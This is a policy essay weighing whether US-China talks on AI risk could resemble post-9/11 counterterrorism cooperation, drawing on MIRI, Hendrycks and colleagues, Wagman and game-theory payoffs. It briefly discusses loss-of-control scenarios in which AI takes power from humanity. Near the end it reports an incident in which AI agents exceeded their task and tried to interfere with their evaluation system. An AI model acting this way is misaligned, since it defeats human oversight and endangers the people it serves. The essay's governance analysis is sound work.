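In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, treat misuse and loss of control as separate risks. They define misuse as malicious or careless people causing a catastrophe with AI, and loss of control as AI taking power away from humanity while pursuing its own goals. They expect loss of control to happen by default if companies soon build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at every strategically important task.

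Washington and Beijing can try to keep AI from terrorists without limiting what they build themselves. To prevent misaligned AI, which pursues aims its makers did not intend, they would have to restrain their own companies, which are the most likely to build it. The fight against al-Qaeda resembled the first task, because the United States, Russia and China did not have to limit their own armed forces.

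### The case for a coalition

Days before the Beijing summit, the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman compared it to Richard Nixon's 1972 meeting with Mao Zedong, which made the United States and China tacit allies against the Soviet Union. In his column, reprinted in the Oman Observer as *US, China have a common foe. It's not the USSR* (2026), he describes the new foe as small groups armed with AI and writes that "two guys in a cave with a laptop" could attack any country's critical infrastructure. Such groups are much more like al-Qaeda than the Soviet Union, which was a great power with an army on China's border.

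MIRI makes a more detailed historical argument about misaligned AI. It wants the United States and China to lead an international halt to developing more capable AI. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the halt to a wartime alliance and lists seven coalitions of former or current rivals, from the Greek cities that united against Persia in 481 BC to the campaign against the Islamic State. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. Winston Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, sided with the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it.

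MIRI thinks governments would behave the same way if they took superintelligence as seriously as they took the Nazis. It argues that giving up some of the benefits of AI for a while should be manageable, since the United States spent more than 40 percent of its national income on the Second World War at the war's peak.

The list omits the coalition formed after September 11. All seven examples are coalitions that formed, so they cannot show how often rivals faced a common danger and failed to unite. Six of the seven enemies were states or empires with large armies, the kind of danger Waltz would expect to bring rivals together. The exception is the Islamic State, which the United States and Russia mostly fought separately.

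MIRI concedes that "coalitions only last so long as their threat does". By its own dates, three of the seven coalitions ended after about two years, and the longest lasted ten. MIRI thinks a halt to AI development might have to last decades. It also accepts that a critic could call the AI threat unclear, internal or impossible to defeat, and hopes the threat will become clear in time for governments to act.

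### The narrower case for nonproliferation

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang fear that widely available AI with the skills of a hacker or virologist would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. They want governments to keep dangerous AI from such people, as they already try to do with nuclear and biological weapons. The United States and China could share this aim and remain rivals, since neither would gain from a terrorist having a new pathogen.

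The record after September 11 supports this proposal better than it supports a grand coalition. American-Russian work against nuclear terrorism outlasted the friendship between Bush and Putin, though the two governments did less of it after 2014. But nuclear material is rare and hard to make. Zheng, one of Chan's Chinese respondents, points out that governments kept nuclear weapons from non-state actors partly through strict controls on materials, which have no close equivalent for AI models.

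Hendrycks and his coauthors propose deterrence between rival states, in which each power would threaten to sabotage any AI project that might let the other dominate it. Barnett and Scher notice that this plan conflicts with nonproliferation, because security at AI companies would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for a rival government to see their work and interfere. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that deterrence would probably slow AI development without permanently stopping it, and could lead to military escalation.

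Shlomit Wagman, who once led Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing, sees a better model for AI in her old field. In an article for Fortune (2026), she describes the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against both crimes. Banks compete fiercely across borders, and none can contain the danger alone. The task force combined common standards with expert reviews and consequences for countries that did not comply. She says it changed behavior on a large scale without a treaty that would have taken decades to ratify.

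This is probably the most encouraging precedent from counterterrorism, but it applies less well to AI. According to Wagman, the rules worked because the coalition behind them was wide enough to make evasion costly. The United States and China develop the great majority of leading AI models, so other countries would find it hard to punish either one by refusing to do business with it.

### Why others doubt it

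In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe. But she says both have also declared AI valuable for global competition, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together". Other analysts told ABC that modest steps were possible.

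In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Werbach (2025) explains that the United States and China both want AI that does what its makers intend. But armies and intelligence services can use many of the abilities that make AI dangerous, such as finding unknown flaws in software or persuading people to become spies, and Werbach expects neither government to give these up. This is a stronger objection to a ban than to nonproliferation, because a government that keeps a hacking tool for itself can still want to keep it from criminals.

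### Who decides what is dangerous?

Governments that could not agree on who was a terrorist may also disagree about who is misusing AI. The chair's statement at China's World AI Conference called for cooperation against abuse of AI by terrorists, "extremist groups" and international criminals, according to Tsinghua CISS, the Chinese center that helps run the dialogue Chan took part in. The 2001 Shanghai convention named extremism as one of the "three evils", and China has applied that label to Uighurs who had hurt no one.

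Chan's proposal to share information about people who try to misuse AI could therefore cause trouble. Uighur prisoners at Guantánamo said that the Americans had given Chinese interrogators personal files on them and their families. If Beijing asked for an exile's conversations with an American chatbot, Washington would similarly have to decide whether to hand them over. Chan does not discuss this possibility.

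The governments could avoid part of the problem by agreeing on which acts to prohibit instead of which people. Qi, another of Chan's respondents, recommends focusing on specific dangerous uses without waiting for agreement on political values. For example, both countries could agree that AI should not help anyone make a pathogen, whatever the person's cause.

Cooperation would be harder on propaganda. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), published by the Geneva security institute GCSP, lists large-scale persuasion and manipulation among four risks that "nobody disputes", but the Chinese government would probably count as manipulation some political speech that Americans consider legitimate. Hackers would also be difficult, because a government may tolerate those who attack only its rival. Russia similarly left Hamas and Hezbollah off its terrorist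 list because they did not threaten Russia.

Misaligned AI is closer to a true common enemy, since no government would knowingly protect a system it could not control. But officials would still have to decide which systems are misaligned. If a Chinese company's chatbot criticized the Communist Party, the company might call it misaligned, while few Americans would consider it dangerous. A column in Jewish World Review reports that Beijing's concern has been shifting from what AI systems say to what they can do, which should make agreement easier.

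The United States and China already describe many AI risks in similar terms. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 American and Chinese government and company documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. They collected the documents in April 2024, when Biden's executive order on AI was still in force, so the American position has changed since. Similar language is also weak evidence of future cooperation. Most Russians supported the American-led war on terrorism in 2004, but the American and Russian governments did little for each other.

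Someone also has to test the AI systems. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that if no agency can evaluate models and define thresholds, an endorsement by the two presidents will produce "a channel rather than a process". Bush and Putin agreed on a joint plan for the Pankisi Gorge, but it also achieved little. Asia Society expects the AI talks to address loss of control over AI only in "the most optimistic scenario".

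### What each side expects in return

Bush and Putin never wrote down what Russia would receive for its help, and each later thought he had given more than he got. American and Chinese expectations for the AI talks may differ just as much. Bessent has said that Washington will put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the rules for AI models and "roll those out to the world" (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Former American officials see the talks as a way to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

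Some people in China already fear that sharing safety data is a trick to obtain Chinese secrets, according to *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*. In that article, Tong Zhao, an arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, says that Chinese strategists generally distrust agreements with a technologically superior country. Memories of the nineteenth-century "unequal treaties" have also made Chinese officials wary of deals that might slow their country's development, according to the article. American chip controls add to the suspicion. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* blames Washington's aggressive approach for undermining progress toward a global framework for AI safety.

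MacCarthy and Schonander, whose proposal PYMNTS summarizes, want the two countries to exchange testing methods and information about risks without asking for concessions in return, and to keep other disputes out of the talks. Because neither government would give anything up, there would be no bargain to break and little reason for either to feel cheated. By the measure of Downs and colleagues, however, such cooperation would be shallow unless the governments shared information they would normally keep from a rival.

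The United States gave a rival that kind of information in the early 1960s, when it shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear explosions, with the Soviet Union. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, use the case to show that a leading country may share technology because doing so serves its own interests. Americans were safer if nobody could fire a Soviet weapon without permission, so the United States had a reason to help even if it received nothing in return.

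A reliable way of keeping AI under control could be worth sharing for the same reason. But safety methods often make AI more useful too. For example, when companies train models on people's ratings of their answers, the models give fewer harmful answers but also become better products. An American company that shared such a method might help a Chinese competitor catch up. Bucknall and colleagues therefore favor joint work on shared protocols and on ways to verify what each side is doing with AI.

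American and Chinese scientists have cooperated more easily than their governments. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* reports that joint research on AI governance intensified during Trump's second term while cooperation on policy broke down. The research may help officials agree later, but it does not oblige either government to restrain its companies.

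### Could AI look like another color revolution?

In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) warn that Beijing might neglect safety to catch up, or even start a war, if it saw American leadership in AI as a threat to the Communist Party's rule. They mention the possibility that Washington would use AI to stir up dissent inside China. In April 2025 they did not think China's leaders saw AI as a threat to party rule "quite yet". They advise the United States to reassure China's leaders that it does not want to destabilize their authority.

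The color revolutions, which Brundage and Werner do not discuss, suggest that reassurance would be difficult. Bush and Putin agreed in September 2005 to a dialogue about the former Soviet states, but it did not prevent Putin's speech in Munich. Bush could not easily have reassured him, because American support for democracy was public and much of it came from private groups that the president did not control. American AI companies are private too, and their chatbots will discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square with anyone who asks. Bessent's promise to spread "U.S. values" is also unlikely to calm Chinese leaders.

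Brundage and Werner see one reason for optimism. The Trump administration may find it easier to make a narrow deal on safety because it cares less about promoting a liberal international order than its predecessors did. Bush, for example, was promising in 2005 to end tyranny.

A misaligned AI that seized power would end the Communist Party's rule along with every other government's, so the Party has good reason to fear one. Xi said in Washington in September that AI development should always be "under human control". But verifying an agreement on misaligned AI might require the United States and China to let foreign inspectors into their data centers. Chinese leaders might decide that the inspectors were the greater danger, as Islam Karimov decided about the American base in Uzbekistan, although an inspector has much less influence in a country than an air base does.

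### Is the danger large enough?

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, calculate the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism by multiplying three quantities: how often people attempt attacks, how often those attempts succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. They think AI planning tools will probably raise the first two. They are less sure about the third, because a terrorist with a good plan still has to obtain materials and carry out the attack. They warn that they are judging the direction of each change and can say little about its size.

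If AI doubled both the number of attempts and the rate of success, expected harm would be four times as high. Mueller and Stewart put an American's annual chance of dying in a terrorist attack in the United States after 2001 at 1 in 110 million, so that chance would rise to 1 in 27.5 million. This is still far below 1 in 1 million, the level at which people tend to stop accepting a risk. To reach that level, the average attack would also have to become more than 27 times as deadly.

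AI is unlikely to make an ordinary bombing much worse, but an engineered disease could easily kill far more people than any past terrorist attack. The view that terrorism is too small a danger to change relations between great powers therefore applies to many kinds of AI misuse, but perhaps not to biological weapons. The doubling is hypothetical, and past death tolls are a poor guide to how many people a new kind of attack would kill.

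Misaligned AI could meet Waltz's standard, because it might destroy or dominate a great power. ABC News reported that a leading safety researcher at Anthropic estimated a 10 percent chance that AI could "kill all humans" over the next decade. Spread evenly over ten years, that is about 1 in 95 a year, roughly 10,000 times the limit of 1 in 1 million. Even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be about ten times the limit.

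Governments act on what they believe, however, and analysts who spoke to ABC disagreed about how likely such a catastrophe is. MIRI does not expect Washington and Beijing to be equally convinced. It thinks either government could plausibly be fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone while the other has enough doubt to hesitate.

Belief in the danger may still not be enough to produce restraint. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. Wagman (2026) adds in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each government is confident enough that the other is also restrained. The invented numbers below show why by giving the value of each outcome to a government that takes misaligned AI seriously.

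| | The rival restrains itself | The rival races ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The government restrains itself | 3 | 0 |
| The government races ahead | 2 | 1 |

The government does better by making the same choice as its rival. If the rival holds back, for example, the government gets 3 by holding back and 2 by racing. If the rival is equally likely to race or hold back, both choices are worth 1.5 on average, so the government will hold back only if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to do the same.

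A government that thinks the danger is slight might assign a payoff of 4 to winning the race alone. Racing would then be the better choice whatever its rival did, just as doing nothing was the better choice for the free riders in Sandler's example.

Fear of the rival can have much the same effect. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that officials may accept a high risk of losing control of AI if falling behind another country seems worse. If holding back alone is worth −5 instead of 0, the government needs to be about 86 percent sure that its rival will hold back before it will do so itself.

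Two governments could therefore both believe the danger is real and still race. Wagman proposes making cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that each government has a reason to comply. This seems more realistic than waiting for the governments to trust each other, but it would require much more than the channel and dialogue the two countries agreed on in 2026.

### Where the comparison fails

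Unlike al-Qaeda, advanced AI is something the three powers are competing to own. Trump told reporters in September, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Even people who want to slow AI development worry about losing. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown that month, he pointed out that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

Cooperation on AI is harder than the terrorism record alone would suggest. Russia and China gave up nothing they wanted when American forces destroyed al-Qaeda's camps. The Security Council would hardly have voted unanimously if they had hoped to use the camps themselves. Brundage and Werner think American and Chinese interests in AI align on the most extreme outcomes, since neither country wants humanity to die out, but conflict on less extreme ones, where each wants to gain more power than the other. Much of the disagreement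 is likely to be about those ordinary gains, so arms control may be a better guide than counterterrorism.

The September 11 attacks also happened in public on a single morning, and the Security Council condemned them the next day. Misaligned AI may not produce an event like that. Wagman describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI agents went beyond their assigned task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. The incident alarmed specialists but did not shock the public as the fall of the World Trade Center did. A terrorist attack using AI might be as visible as September 11. But Zheng warns that AI makes it harder to tell who is responsible, and an attack that each government blamed on the other would drive them apart.

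Wagman wants governments to agree on warning signs in advance, because it may be too late to act once a disaster happens. Her examples include rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself. If the agreed signs appeared, companies would have to slow or pause particular work.

The years before September 11 give some reason to doubt that governments would act on such signs. Russia had urged joint action against bin Laden since 1998, and George Tenet had named terrorism among the top concerns for American security by early 2001. The United States and Russia had supported United Nations sanctions on the Taliban and begun limited cooperation. But Putin accepted American bases in Central Asia only after thousands of people had died. Wagman's pact would avoid part of this problem by committing governments beforehand, but they would have to sign it without a disaster to persuade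 them.

The war in Afghanistan also brought an early victory. The Taliban lost Kabul within about two months of the attacks, and Russia shared much less intelligence afterward. Cooperation to restrain AI might last longer because no similar victory would make it seem unnecessary. But leaders would also have little to show for their restraint, since the best result would be that nothing happened. MIRI wants a halt in development to last until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. The leading country would be tempted to announce that they did, and its rival would have reason to doubt the announcement.

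### How much one case can prove

The record after September 11 is a single case, covering American relations with Russia and China. It can show that a common enemy is not always enough to produce deep cooperation, but not how often that happens. MIRI's seven coalitions are all cases in which rivals united, so they cannot show how often rivals facing a common enemy fail to unite. A fair test would need a list of occasions when rivals faced a common danger, compiled without regard to whether they united.

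The balance of power was also different in 2001. The United States was far stronger than either Russia or China, and it could drive out the Taliban with modest help. In AI, China is close enough behind the United States that American restraint alone would achieve much less. China's help therefore matters more now, and Washington might be willing to make larger concessions to get it, but China is also a more serious rival.

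It is also early to judge the AI talks. Washington and Beijing announced them in May 2026, seven months ago. Seven months after September 11, Bush and Putin were about to sign an arms treaty and create the NATO-Russia Council, and an observer could reasonably have concluded that a common enemy had brought the two countries together.
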